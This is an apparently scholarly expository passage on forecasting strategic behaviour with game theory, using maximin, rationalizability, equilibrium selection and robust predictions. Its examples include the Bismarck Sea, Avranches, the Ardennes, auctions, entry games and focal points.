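This time the cautious choices are not stable. If Bradley expects a withdrawal, he prefers to send his troops east, which gives him a 5 instead of a 4. If von Kluge expects that, he prefers to attack and close the gap. If Bradley expects the attack, he holds his troops and encircles the Germans. If von Kluge expects that, he withdraws, and both are back at their cautious choices. No other pair of pure strategies is stable either, because reinforcing the gap is worse for Bradley than holding his troops, whatever von Kluge does. Von Neumann's solution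 in such cases is for each side to use a mixed strategy.

Bradley can guarantee himself only a 4, but he could guarantee a 5 if a spy told him von Kluge's choice before he made his own. In the Bismarck Sea, Kenney could guarantee a 2 with or without a spy, so a spy could have helped him only if the Japanese were about to make a mistake.

Bradley did hold his troops. The Germans attacked early on 7 August and suffered a disastrous defeat. In Koudela's account, both generals had reasoned well, but Hitler forced von Kluge to attack. Hitler had ordered the attack on 2 August, and von Kluge had spent the following days planning it. Because Hitler made the decision, a forecaster needed to study his options rather than von Kluge's.

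Ravid (1990), in *Military Decision, Game Theory and Intelligence*, argues that facts that emerged much later bear on the core of Haywood's paper. It isn't clear whether his correction concerns one battle or both, because Ravid refers to a single "historical case", while Koudela cites him as showing that Haywood got details wrong in the battles he analysed generally. Ravid's title suggests that the correction concerns intelligence, and such a correction would affect the two cases very differently.

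If Kenney had secretly learned that the convoy was going north, he would still have searched north, and Haywood's analysis of his choice would still hold. At Avranches, if Bradley had known of the attack in advance, holding the troops would have been his best response even without any caution. He may have known, because Allied codebreakers were reading German signals in Normandy. His decision would then be poor evidence that he planned against the enemy's capabilities, since a commander who knew the enemy's intentions would have given the same order.

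### When caution predicts the enemy

Searching north guaranteed Kenney two days of bombing, even if the Japanese commander had picked his route by tossing a coin. The strength of maximin as advice is that, as long as the table is right, the guarantee holds however well or badly the enemy chooses.

Predicting the enemy's choice requires much more. The Japanese had to want to avoid bombing as much as Kenney wanted to inflict it, and they had to see the same table. If they had expected the bad weather to the south, the same cautious reasoning would have sent them south. The table also had to contain a stable pair of choices. Without one, each side has a reason to abandon its cautious choice once it expects the other to choose cautiously.

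The enemy must also be trying to limit its losses, which is not always true of the losing side. As a student at the Air War College in 1950, Haywood argued that caution suits a strong power, which can win by playing safe, while a weaker one has to take chances. At Avranches, attacking exposed the Germans to the worst of the six outcomes, but it was also the only way to reach the two they would have liked best. A staff that assumed the Germans would limit their losses would have predicted a withdrawal, whereas one that took the doctrine more literally and asked only what the Germans were able to do would have been ready for the attack without predicting it.

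This suggests a modest use for the list of capabilities, as a set forecast that the enemy will take one of the listed actions. If those actions are attack and withdrawal, the planner prepares for both. The forecast is useful only if the list is complete, and maximin does not test whether it is.

### An option missing from the list

On 10 May 1940, Germany attacked in the west. French and British commanders expected the main attack to come through central Belgium and sent their best mobile forces there. Most of the German armour instead came through the Ardennes, a region of wooded hills and narrow roads further south. It crossed the river Meuse at Sedan on 13 May and reached the Channel a week later, cutting off the armies in Belgium.

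French commanders' list of German options included an attack through the Ardennes, but only a slow one. In a 1938 map exercise, General Gaston Prételat had assumed that German troops could reach the Meuse in about 60 hours. But the high command thought an attacker would then need many more days to bring up the heavy guns for a crossing, which would give French reserves time to arrive. The Germans used aircraft in place of much of that artillery and crossed on the fourth day.

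An example with invented numbers shows how such a gap affects maximin. Suppose the defender can either advance into Belgium or hold its mobile forces back, and its payoffs are as follows.

| | Attack through Belgium | Attack on the fortified border | Fast attack through the Ardennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Advance** | 5 | 6 | −10 |
| **Hold back** | 4 | 6 | 3 |

Suppose a defender follows the most cautious rule available, choosing the option with the best worst case, but leaves out the last column. The worst case is then 5 from advancing and 4 from holding back, so the defender advances. The attacker's cautious choice in that smaller table is Belgium, so the forecast looks as solid as the one for the Bismarck Sea. But if the attacker takes the omitted option, the defender gets −10, the worst result in the table. With the last column included, the same rule would have led the defender to hold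 back.

Adding a column can only lower a row's worst case or leave it unchanged. Leaving out a feasible option can therefore make the maximin choice look safer than it is, while including impossible options can make the defender too cautious. For example, a defender that also listed an impossible landing by a million paratroopers might keep its army around the capital. Planners have to decide which options are feasible before they can use maximin, and the French planners went wrong at that stage.

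Game theorists use the word *unawareness* for the more extreme case in which a player never thinks of an option, rather than thinking it unlikely. A general who gives an attack a 1% chance can post a few scouts in case it comes, but one who has never thought of the attack cannot consider whether scouts are worth posting. Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved in 1998 that standard models of knowledge, which start from a fixed list of possible states of the world, leave no room for real unawareness.

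Later models, such as Joseph Halpern and Leandro Rêgo's, give each player a separate version of the game. Each version contains only the moves that player has thought of, along with the player's beliefs about which versions the others have in mind. In equilibrium, each player does what is best in the game they believe they are playing. With the numbers above, a defender unaware of the fast attack chooses from the two-column table and advances. An attacker who knows this uses the defender's table to predict the advance and the full table to find the best reply, which is to go through the Ardennes.

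An outside observer who knew both versions could forecast both moves. So unawareness doesn't in itself make behaviour unpredictable, but the observer needs to know what each player has thought of as well as what each can do. This is harder to find out than the number of tanks, and it seems to bring back much of the difficulty of judging intentions that a doctrine of capabilities was meant to avoid.

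Halpern and Rêgo also allow for a player who suspects that the opponent has a move the player hasn't thought of. Such a player can't work out a best response to the unknown move but can keep some resources in reserve to deal with it. The French high command had not done this in 1940. When Winston Churchill asked General Maurice Gamelin on 16 May where his strategic reserve was, Gamelin replied that there wasn't one.

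### An agent that changes its own list

A list that is complete when the forecaster writes it can also be wrong by the time the agent acts, because the agent has deliberately removed an option. The standard example is the game of *chicken*, in which two drivers head straight towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. O'Neill traces the idea to Bertrand Russell, who used this teenage dare as an analogy for the arms race in 1957, and to Anatol Rapoport, who defined it as a mathematical game in 1965. In the following version, A's payoff comes first in each cell.

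| | B swerves | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A drives on** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Under maximin, both drivers swerve, because a driver who swerves loses at most 1 and one who drives on could lose 10. This is sensible advice for a cautious driver, but it is an unstable forecast, because if A is sure that B will swerve, A does better to drive on. The game has two stable pairs of pure strategies. In each pair, one driver swerves and the other drives on, and the table gives no reason to expect one pair rather than the other.

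The strategist Herman Kahn described a tactic in which A pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window where B can see it. A can no longer swerve, so the top row of the table no longer applies. B now has to choose between −1 for swerving and −10 for driving on, so B swerves. A forecaster who couldn't tell which of the two stable pairs would occur can now predict both drivers' behaviour with some confidence.

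In chicken, driver A gains by losing an option because both drivers want to avoid a crash, which gives driver B a reason to make way. Someone choosing alone cannot gain from having fewer options, because they can always ignore an unwanted one. Losing options also cannot raise the payoff that a player can guarantee in a zero-sum game, because the remaining options were already available. Hitler's order at Avranches removed withdrawal from von Kluge's feasible set, and any opponent who knew about it could only benefit.

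The economist Thomas Schelling built much of his theory of bargaining on such moves, which he called *commitments*. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) argues that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself. In one of his examples, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay no more than $16,000. Simply saying that $16,000 is the limit is unlikely to convince the seller, who can guess that the buyer would pay more if pressed.

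Schelling's buyer therefore makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Before the bet, paying $18,000 would have left him $2,000 better off than not buying. After it, the same price would leave him $3,000 worse off. He can still pay $18,000 but no longer wants to, and he can prove this by showing the seller the contract. So a commitment can work by changing the payoffs as well as by removing an option, and a forecaster who checked only what the buyer could afford would miss this one.

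In a game of chicken, driver A can commit to going straight by throwing the steering wheel out of the window. This works only if driver B finds out in time and cannot do the same first. If B is looking at the radio when A throws out the wheel, B still thinks A can swerve, and A has only lost the ability to avoid a crash. A also isn't committed if A can secretly put the wheel back, and B might drive on if B suspects this.

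A forecaster can address this by adding the earlier move to the list. If only A can remove the wheel, and B is certain to see it, the forecaster can easily predict that A will remove it, B will swerve, and A will get 1, the highest payoff in the table. If both drivers can remove their wheels, each wants to be the one who does, but neither wants both to. The forecaster then faces the original problem one step earlier, except that if both drivers throw out their wheels at the same moment, neither can swerve afterwards.

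## Ruling out options that no rational player would take

The forecasts for the convoy and for von Kluge assumed a cautious enemy. A forecaster can assume less, only that the players are rational and that their rationality, options and payoffs are common knowledge. Each player then chooses a best response to some belief about what the others will do, though that belief may be wrong. This is enough to rule out some options, and in certain games all but one.

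### Repeated elimination

The forecaster works in rounds.

1. Cross out every dominated option of every player.
2. In the smaller game that remains, cross out any option that is now dominated.
3. Repeat until a round removes nothing.

Suppose the two shopkeepers from the pricing game can each charge £4, £3 or £2 for an item that costs them nothing. Six customers come each morning and buy one item each. If the prices are the same, the customers split evenly between the shops. If one shop is £1 cheaper, it gets five of them, and if it is £2 cheaper, it gets all six. The table gives each shop's takings in pounds, with A's first.

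| | B charges £4 | B charges £3 | B charges £2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A charges £4** | 12, 12 | 4, 15 | 0, 12 |
| **A charges £3** | 15, 4 | 9, 9 | 3, 10 |
| **A charges £2** | 12, 0 | 10, 3 | 6, 6 |

The first round eliminates £4 because A makes more by charging £3 than £4, whatever B charges (15 against 12, 9 against 4, and 3 against 0), and the same is true of B. The £3 price remains after this round because it is A's best price if B charges £4.

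In the second round, B can charge only £3 or £2. A now does better with £2 whichever of these B charges (£10 against £9, and £6 against £3), so £3 is ruled out too. The only remaining outcome is that both charge £2 and make £6 each.

Each round after the first requires another level of knowledge about the players' rationality. A only has to be rational to drop £4. To drop £3, A must also know B's payoffs and know that B is rational, since £3 would be A's best price if B irrationally charged £4. If the shops could also charge £5, the elimination would take three rounds. A would then drop £3 only if A also knew that B knew that A was rational, because B has a good reason to charge £4 if B thinks A might charge £5.

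The forecaster can therefore choose how many rounds of elimination to apply. A forecaster who believes the shopkeepers are rational, but isn't sure they expect each other to be, can stop after the first round and forecast that each will charge £3 or £2. Stopping early is often wise, since experiments with number-guessing games suggest that many people reason only a few steps ahead.

At Avranches, the procedure stops sooner. The first round removes Bradley's dominated option of reinforcing the gap, and no other option can be eliminated. The forecast is that Bradley will hold or go east and that von Kluge will attack or withdraw. This is vaguer than the maximin forecast, but it includes the attack that took place.

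### Rationalizable options

In matching pennies, the procedure removes no options. Heads is the matcher's best response if she expects heads, and tails is her best response if she expects tails. Both of her opponent's options survive for the same reason.

The surviving options are the *rationalizable* ones. An option is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about what the others will do, where the belief gives positive probability only to options that the others could justify in the same way. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, argued that rationality alone cannot exclude any of these options and does not require players to choose a Nash equilibrium. Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently reached the same concept by asking what an observer can infer from the players' rationality and information.

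A matcher can justify showing heads by what she believes about her opponent. She expects him to show heads because she thinks he expects tails from her. She thinks he expects tails because he believes she expects tails from him, and she supposes he believes this because he thinks she thinks he expects heads. The next step returns to the start of the argument, so she can continue it forever without attributing a mistake in reasoning to anyone. Her opponent can justify tails just as well. If he shows tails, she loses her penny, though her only error was a wrong guess. A Nash equilibrium rules out such errors by requiring the players' beliefs to be correct.

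To find the rationalizable options by elimination, the forecaster also has to compare each option with mixtures of the others. Suppose the matcher can also refuse to play, for a fee of half a penny. Refusing is better than playing either side of the coin when that side would have lost, so neither heads nor tails dominates it. But tossing the coin gives her an average of zero whatever her opponent does, which is better than losing half a penny. This mixed strategy therefore dominates refusing, and no belief could make refusing a best response, because under any belief at least one side of the coin has an expected payoff of zero or more.

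Pearce proved that these two tests always agree when there are finitely many options, meaning that some mixed strategy dominates an option exactly when no belief makes that option a best response. *Equivalence between best responses and undominated* extends the proof to certain infinite sets of options. With three or more players, the tests agree only if a player may believe that the others' choices are correlated.

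The procedure does not remove *weakly dominated* options, such as the convoy's southern route. Such an option sometimes does worse than an alternative, sometimes ties with it and never does better. As Asheim and Dufwenberg note, it can still be rationalizable. A forecaster who wants to exclude it has to assume that the player has some doubt, as the forecast for the convoy did. Removing weakly dominated options is also less reliable, because the result can depend on the order of removal.

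### What bids reveal about bidders

A forecaster who sees people's choices but doesn't know their payoffs can use the same kind of reasoning in reverse. If the people are rational, their choices rule out any payoffs that would have made those choices irrational.

Haile and Tamer (2003), in *Inference with an Incomplete Model of English Auctions*, applied this to ascending auctions, in which bidders call out higher and higher prices until nobody will go further. They wanted to know how much bidders valued the goods, and they made only two assumptions about bidding:

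- Nobody bids more than they are willing to pay.
- Nobody lets a rival win at a price they would be willing to beat.

Suppose the highest bids of three bidders are 50, 70 and 100, and each new bid must be at least 5 above the last. The first assumption implies that the bidders value the good at no less than 50, 70 and 100. The second implies that neither loser values it at more than 105, or they would have bid again. So the lowest bidder's value lies between 50 and 105, and the middle bidder's between 70 and 105. The winner's value has no upper limit.

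These ranges are wide, but many auctions together can say much more about the distribution of values. Let *F* be the share of bidders who value the good at 100 or less. If two bidders have independent values drawn from the same distribution, the probability that the lower of their values is 100 or less is

1 − (1 − *F*)².

The lower value is at least the losing bid and at most the winning bid plus the minimum increase. Suppose the losing bid is 100 or less in 64% of auctions, and the winning bid plus the minimum increase is 100 or less in 51%. The expression above must then lie between 0.51 and 0.64, so *F* is between 0.3 and 0.4. Haile and Tamer repeated this kind of calculation for every price, for different numbers of bidders and for lower-ranked bids, and kept the tightest limits.

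The usual model of these auctions assumes much more. Each bidder holds down a button while the price rises and releases it when the price reaches their value, so the auction ends at the second-highest value. If people really bid like this, with no minimum increase, Haile and Tamer's upper and lower limits meet at the true distribution of values, so their weaker assumptions lose no precision. But wrongly assuming the stricter model can lead to serious errors. In simulations with small bid increases, a method that treated every losing bid as the bidder's value missed the true distribution over most of its range, even allowing for a 90% margin of error.

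Haile and Tamer applied their method to timber auctions that the US Forest Service held in Washington and Oregon between 1982 and 1990. The median winning bid was $55,623, while the median gap between the top two bids was only $309. They called the resulting limits on the distribution of values "quite tight".

They were less successful at finding the best reserve price, the minimum the seller will accept. If allowing the harvest cost the Forest Service $20 per thousand board feet of timber, the most profitable reserve price was somewhere between $62.40 and $109.65. The table gives their estimates for the ends and midpoint of this range. Each pair of figures comes from the two extreme distributions of values, and the changes in profit are per thousand board feet.

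| Reserve price | Change in profit | Chance that nobody bids |
|---|---|---|
| $62.40 | −$2.78 to +$6.96 | 0% to 2% |
| $86.02 | −$2.74 to +$6.67 | 7% to 12% |
| $109.65 | −$18.57 to +$1.74 | 19% to 41% |

The range for the best price is wide because different prices can bring similar profits, so a small uncertainty about bidders' values leaves many candidates. It was still narrow enough for Haile and Tamer to conclude that the actual reserve price, which averaged about $54, was well below the most profitable level. The Forest Service had aims besides profit, but it could now see roughly what a higher reserve price would do.

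The two assumptions are weak, but they can fail. In an internet auction with a fixed closing time, someone may win with a last-second bid that a rival has no time to beat. The calculation also requires bidders' values to be independent after accounting for the known features of each tract. *Incomplete English auction models with heterogeneity* (Chesher and Rosen, 2017) keeps the two assumptions about bidding but drops this requirement, so its method can handle cases where something the researcher cannot see makes a good more valuable to everyone.

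### Small changes in beliefs about beliefs

Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, proved that any rationalizable option becomes the only rationalizable one after a suitable small change in the players' beliefs. So when several options are rationalizable, no further principle for choosing among them, such as expecting players to coordinate on the outcome that is best for all of them, gives a forecast that survives every small error about those beliefs.

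Their argument generalises Ariel Rubinstein's 1989 *email game*. In the following version, with Weinstein and Yildiz's payoffs multiplied by five, two generals each decide whether to attack. A general who holds back gets 0. In ordinary conditions, each gets 2 if both attack, and a general who attacks alone gets −3. If it is common knowledge that conditions are ordinary, both options are rationalizable, because attacking is a best response for a general who thinks the other is at least 60% likely to attack.

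Now suppose conditions are equally likely to be ordinary or bad. In bad conditions, a general who attacks gets −2 if the other also attacks and −7 if not, so neither should attack. Only the first general sees the conditions. If they are ordinary, his computer sends the second general a message, her computer automatically confirms it, his confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has an even chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does.

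If the second general receives nothing, conditions are bad with probability 2/3, since bad conditions have a probability of 1/2 and a lost first message has a probability of 1/4. In bad conditions the first general holds back. Even if he would attack in ordinary conditions, attacking would bring her an average of

2/3 × (−7) + 1/3 × 2 = −4,

so she holds back.

If the first general has sent a message and received no reply, he knows that conditions are ordinary. But his message is twice as likely to have been lost as the second general's reply, so with probability 2/3 she received nothing and will hold back. Attacking would bring him at most 2/3 × (−3) + 1/3 × 2 = −4/3, so he holds back too. The same reasoning applies to the second general if she received one message and heard no more, and then to every later stage. After twenty messages, both generals know that conditions are ordinary, know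 that the other knows it, and so on for many steps, yet holding back is still their only rationalizable option.

The result reverses if the alternative to ordinary conditions is ideal conditions, in which attacking brings 6 with help and 1 alone, so a general should attack whatever the other does. A second general who receives nothing thinks there is a 2/3 chance that conditions are ideal and the first general will attack, so attacking brings her at least 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × (−3) = 3. At each later stage, attacking brings at least 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × (−3) = 1/3, so the generals always attack. The generals behave in opposite ways in the two versions, even though a forecaster who checked their first twenty levels of knowledge would find no difference.

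The general theorem has four conditions:

- The game has finitely many players and options.
- The forecaster's original model allows only finitely many possible payoffs and states of belief.
- Any option could be the best whatever the others did, under some payoffs that nobody has ruled out as a matter of common knowledge. In the email game, the bad and ideal conditions play this role.
- Two states of belief count as close if they nearly agree up to some high level, however much they differ beyond it.

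Weinstein and Yildiz show that, under these conditions, a forecast from a narrower principle is robust only if it was already true of every rationalizable option. The forecaster may suspect that a little more information would reveal a single answer, but cannot know in advance which one. The theorem does not affect forecasts from elimination alone. If only one option is rationalizable, as in the three-price game, it remains the only one after any sufficiently small change in beliefs.

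### Which changes are realistic

One reply is that the email game looks close to the original only once the generals have exchanged messages. Before that, there is an even chance that conditions are not ordinary, which is not a small change. Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris proposed in 1997 that a game should count as nearby only if the original payoffs are highly likely from the start. By that test, a nearby game can still make both generals hold back, but none can force them to attack.

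Weinstein and Yildiz accept this approach where there is a real earlier stage with known probabilities, and they agree that a forecaster with a view about those probabilities can say more. Suppose the forecaster initially thought that common knowledge and the two email versions were equally likely, and then learned that both generals had at least twenty levels of knowledge. An exchange of messages lasts that long less than once in a million times, so common knowledge is by far the more likely explanation. But they argue that in many situations no such earlier stage exists, and that people simply have beliefs, which the theorist describes by adding an earlier stage.

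Another reply concerns the condition on payoffs. Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, argues that dropping all common knowledge about payoffs is often an unnecessarily demanding test. For instance, if both generals took it for granted that attacking alone is never worthwhile, the ideal conditions could not occur, and no change in their beliefs would make attacking the only rationalizable option. This reply seems strong for single encounters with familiar stakes, but it is weaker for long relationships. Weinstein and Yildiz's *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games* shows that a similar result holds for endlessly repeated games even when the players believe that the payoffs of the repeated game are common knowledge. Wang (2026), in *Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, works out when such a theorem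 holds for games with several stages.

Real generals are also unlikely to reason through twenty levels of messages. *Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté* (Heifetz and Kets, 2018) shows that narrower forecasts can be robust if the theory does not assume that every player can reason without limit. The chain of reasoning in the email game works only if each general expects the other to follow it all the way from the first lost message. A general who doubts this may still attack after twenty confirmations. To predict the attack, a forecaster needs evidence about how far the generals reason, which a table of payoffs does not contain.

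## Equilibrium forecasts and the problem of several equilibria

When elimination leaves several options, a forecaster has to work out what each player expects the others to do. The usual shortcut is to assume a Nash equilibrium, in which every player's beliefs about the others are correct. This helps only if the players can arrive at correct beliefs and the game has few enough equilibria for the forecast to be informative.

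### When beliefs must form an equilibrium

In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) looked for the weakest assumptions about players' knowledge that guarantee an equilibrium. If all players are rational, know their own payoffs and know what the others will do, their choices form an equilibrium by definition. But this assumes that the players already know each other's choices, which are what the forecaster is trying to predict.

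"Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium" has as a main result that, in a two-player game, the players' beliefs about each other's choices form a Nash equilibrium if each player knows both sets of payoffs, knows that the other is rational, and knows what the other believes. This knowledge only has to be mutual, meaning that neither player needs to know that the other has it.

Matching pennies shows how the argument works. Suppose the matcher's opponent thinks she is 60% likely to show heads, so his best response is tails. She knows his belief and knows he is rational, so she is sure he will show tails, and her best response is also tails. He knows her belief and her rationality too, so he should be certain that she will show tails, which contradicts the 60% he started with. Only fifty-fifty beliefs avoid such a contradiction.

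The theorem applies only to the players' beliefs, so it doesn't make their actual choices in matching pennies any easier to predict.

With three or more players, the conditions are much stronger. The players' beliefs about each other's choices must be common knowledge, and the players must have a *common prior*, meaning that their probabilities differ only because they have different information.

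One of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples adds a third player, Matt, to matching pennies. Matt can take a sure payoff of 2, or a bet that pays 3 if the coins match and nothing if they differ. In the game's only equilibrium the coins match half the time, so the bet is worth 1.5 and Matt takes the 2. But suppose Matt thinks that each coin is equally likely to show heads or tails and that they will match 75% of the time. The bet is then worth 2.25 to him, so he takes it. All three players can be rational, agree about the odds for each coin and know one another's beliefs, and still not be in equilibrium. Aumann and Brandenburger construct one version without a common prior, and another in which the beliefs are mutually known but not common knowledge.

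Even the two-player conditions are demanding, because people rarely know exactly what someone else believes about them. Aumann and Brandenburger suggest that a car buyer might know what the salesman believes about her if she has seen the statistics on customers' bargaining that he relies on, though they don't want to make too much of the story. They add that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can reach an equilibrium by accident without knowing much. *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium* (2023) lists later work that somewhat relaxes the common-knowledge requirement.

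None of this explains how players would come to know each other's beliefs. Ismail (2022) proves in *Mutual knowledge of rationality and correct beliefs in n-person games* that in some games, players can't all know both that everyone is rational and that everyone's beliefs will turn out correct, because the two assumptions contradict each other. The assumptions are always compatible in two-player zero-sum games.

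Zambrano (2005), in *An Impossible Trinity for Interactive Epistemology*, raises a related difficulty using two competing firms. In the earlier example of such firms, each did best to produce 4 tonnes if it expected 4 from its rival, so they are in equilibrium if both expect this. But in the simplest version of the model, each firm treats its rival's output as fixed at 4 tonnes, although the rival would have produced 3 if it had expected 6. Each firm therefore predicts its rival's output correctly but misunderstands how the rival chooses it. Giving the firms more sophisticated theories of each other also makes their own decision rules more complicated, so the theories can still be too simple. Zambrano concludes that reaching an equilibrium by reasoning demands more than being in one.

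### A town with room for one supermarket

Even if players' beliefs form an equilibrium, the forecaster still has to find out which one. Suppose two supermarket chains, A and B, decide at the same time whether to open in a small town that can support only one of them.

| | B opens | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **A opens** | −1, −1 | 2, 0 |
| **A stays out** | 0, 2 | 0, 0 |

No option is dominated, so elimination rules out nothing. There are two equilibria in pure strategies, one in which only A opens and one in which only B does. A forecaster who assumes that the chains will reach one of them can predict that the town will get exactly one supermarket, but not which chain will own it. (There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each chain opens with probability 2/3, and that one doesn't even fix the number.)

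For this reason, economists who study entry have often analysed the number of firms. Timothy Bresnahan and Peter Reiss did so in a 1990 study of car dealers in small, isolated American markets.

Even the forecast of one supermarket depends on assuming equilibrium. If both chains follow maximin, both stay out, because opening might lose them money. Kashaev and Salcedo (2019), in *Discerning Solution Concepts*, show that entry data may not distinguish equilibrium from maximin. In their example, the researcher sees which firms entered which markets but has to estimate how much a rival's presence reduces a firm's profit. Equilibrium can predict exactly the same pattern of entry as maximin if the researcher estimates a smaller reduction and assumes that the more profitable firm enters.

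The two theories can then give different predictions about a new policy. Suppose A has higher costs than before and would lose 0.5 if it opened alone and 3.5 if both opened, while B's payoffs are unchanged. A stays out whatever B does, so B can safely open. The government now offers A a subsidy of 1 for opening where B doesn't. A would make 0.5 by opening alone, so opening is no longer dominated, and B can't be sure that A will stay out. If the chains play a pure equilibrium, one of them still opens. If both are cautious, neither opens, and the town loses the supermarket it would have had without the subsidy.

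In Kashaev and Salcedo's model, the subsidy always reduces the number of unserved markets if firms play pure equilibria, but can increase it if they are cautious. They also give conditions under which the data can separate the theories, mainly that the analyst observes a variable that affects each firm's own profit and varies widely enough, such as the market's distance from the firm's existing network.

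### Cooperation that may or may not happen

In one version of the prisoners' dilemma, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Defection dominates if they play once, but the outcome can be much harder to forecast if they play repeatedly with no known last round.

The *discount factor*, *δ*, is how much a payoff in the next round is worth compared with the same payoff now. It is below 1 if the players are impatient or if the game might end. Suppose both players plan to cooperate until someone defects, and then to defect for ever. Continuing to cooperate is worth

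3 + 3*δ* + 3*δ*² + … = 3/(1 − *δ*),

while defecting now is worth 5, followed by 1 in every later round, or

5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*).

Cooperation is at least as good as defection when *δ* is 1/2 or more. At *δ* = 0.6, for example, cooperation is worth 7.5 and defection 6.5.

But constant defection is also an equilibrium at any discount factor. A player whose opponent always defects gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, and can do nothing to change the opponent's behaviour. A forecaster who knows the payoffs and the players' patience exactly may therefore still not know whether to expect permanent cooperation, permanent defection or something in between.

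The *folk theorem*, which game theorists knew before anyone published it, describes the range of average payoffs that equilibria of a repeated game can produce. Any averages that the players could jointly produce, and that give each player more than the worst result the others can force on them, are the outcome of some equilibrium if the players are patient enough.

In this prisoners' dilemma, a player can always get at least 1 a round by defecting, so the theorem allows every possible pair of averages in which both players get more than 1. On a graph of all possible pairs, these pairs cover two thirds of the area. A forecast that the players will end up in this region would score only 0.33 on Selten's measure even if it were always right.

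In experiments published in 2011, Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette found that cooperation became common among experienced players only when the gains from cooperating and the chance of another round were high enough. It didn't reliably develop just because it could be an equilibrium.

### Focal points

People sometimes coordinate on one equilibrium because of something other than the payoffs. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling described asking a group of people to name heads or tails, with a prize if they named the same side as their partner. Both choosing heads and both choosing tails are equilibria, with identical payoffs. Of 42 people, 36 chose heads. When he asked where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they had not agreed on a place or time, a majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon.

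Schelling called such outcomes *focal points*. A forecast based only on payoffs has to allow both sides of the coin, which scores zero on Selten's measure. Someone who knew that people usually mention heads first could have predicted heads and scored 0.86 − 0.50 = 0.36. That prediction requires knowing the players' language and habits. Schelling's respondents were from New Haven, Connecticut, where many people would have reached New York by train, so people elsewhere might have answered differently.

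Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden tested this in 1994 by asking some people to pick an answer and others to pick the same answer as a partner. People in the second group gave matching answers more often, which suggests that they were looking for an answer that would stand out to both partners rather than giving their own favourite.

Focal points can also lose their power when the players' interests differ slightly. Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich reported in 2008 that about nine in ten people chose Chicago's Sears Tower over a less famous building when both players would gain equally from meeting at either. Agreement fell sharply when payoffs were about $100 and one player would earn a dollar more at one building while the other player would earn a dollar more at the other. A forecast based on the Sears Tower's fame would have been accurate for the game with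 equal payoffs but poor for this nearly identical one.

### Adding requirements to equilibrium

Game theorists have tried to recover precise forecasts by adding requirements, called *refinements*, that rule out some equilibria. One of the best known is Selten's *subgame perfection*, which excludes empty threats. Suppose supermarket chain A now decides first and B sees what it does. In one Nash equilibrium, B plans to open whatever A does, so A stays out. But if A did open, B would lose 1 by opening too and nothing by staying out. Subgame perfection requires each player's plan to be best at every point the game could reach, which leaves only the forecast that A opens and B stays out.

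The refinement doesn't rule out either pure equilibrium when the chains decide simultaneously, because neither relies on a threat. It also leaves both cooperation and constant defection as equilibria in the repeated prisoners' dilemma. No principle that uses only the payoffs could favour one supermarket chain over the other, because the table is the same if they swap names.

Crescenzi (2025), in *A choice-based axiomatization of Nash equilibrium*, shows that any refinement that discards some Nash equilibria has to give up at least one of two plausible principles:

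- If every player has an option that is best whatever the others do, those options together are a solution.
- If the same combination of choices is a solution to two smaller games, it is also a solution to the game that merges their options.

If B were committed to opening, A's best option would be to stay out, and if A were committed to staying out, B's best option would be to open. The first principle therefore makes "only B opens" a solution to both of these smaller games, and the second makes it a solution to the original game. A refinement that discards this equilibrium must violate at least one of the two principles. The refinement may still be right, because real players may have reasons to prefer one equilibrium, but a forecaster who uses it needs to justify it by more than the logic of individual choice.

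### Forecasts that hold whatever the players know

Another reply is to make the forecast less precise but more reliable. Even a forecaster who knows the payoffs often doesn't know what information the players have. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris proposed finding every outcome that could occur in equilibrium given *some* information the players might have. They proved that these outcomes are exactly the *Bayes correlated equilibria*.

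The definition of a Bayes correlated equilibrium uses an imaginary mediator who knows the true situation and privately recommends an option to each player. The recommendations may depend on the situation and on each other. An outcome is a Bayes correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying. The mediator stands in for whatever hints, reports or rumours the players actually receive.

*Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention* (Denti and Ravid, 2023) gives an example with two investors, Ann and Bob. Projects A and B are equally likely to be the better one. Each investor gets 2 if both fund the better project, 1 if both fund the worse one, and 0 if they fund different projects. They could also leave their money in the market, but here that is always slightly worse than funding either project, so they never do.

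Suppose the mediator sends both investors to the worse project with probability *x*, and otherwise sends them to different projects, with each equally likely to get the better one. If Ann obeys, she gets 1 whenever Bob has also been sent to the worse project, an average of *x*. If she always does the opposite, she meets Bob only when the mediator meant to separate them. Half of those times they meet at the better project and half at the worse, which gives her an average of 1.5 × (1 − *x*). She therefore obeys only if

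*x* ≥ 1.5 × (1 − *x*),

or *x* ≥ 0.6.

When *x* = 0.6 and the mediator sends Ann to project A, she can infer that B is the better project with probability 0.8, but also that Bob has a 60% chance of funding A. Both projects then have an expected payoff of 0.6, so she has no reason to disobey. According to Denti and Ravid, no information could leave the investors with less than this. The most they can get is 2, so the forecast is that each will average between 0.6 and 2. The range is wide, but the forecaster can find it without knowing what information the investors have.

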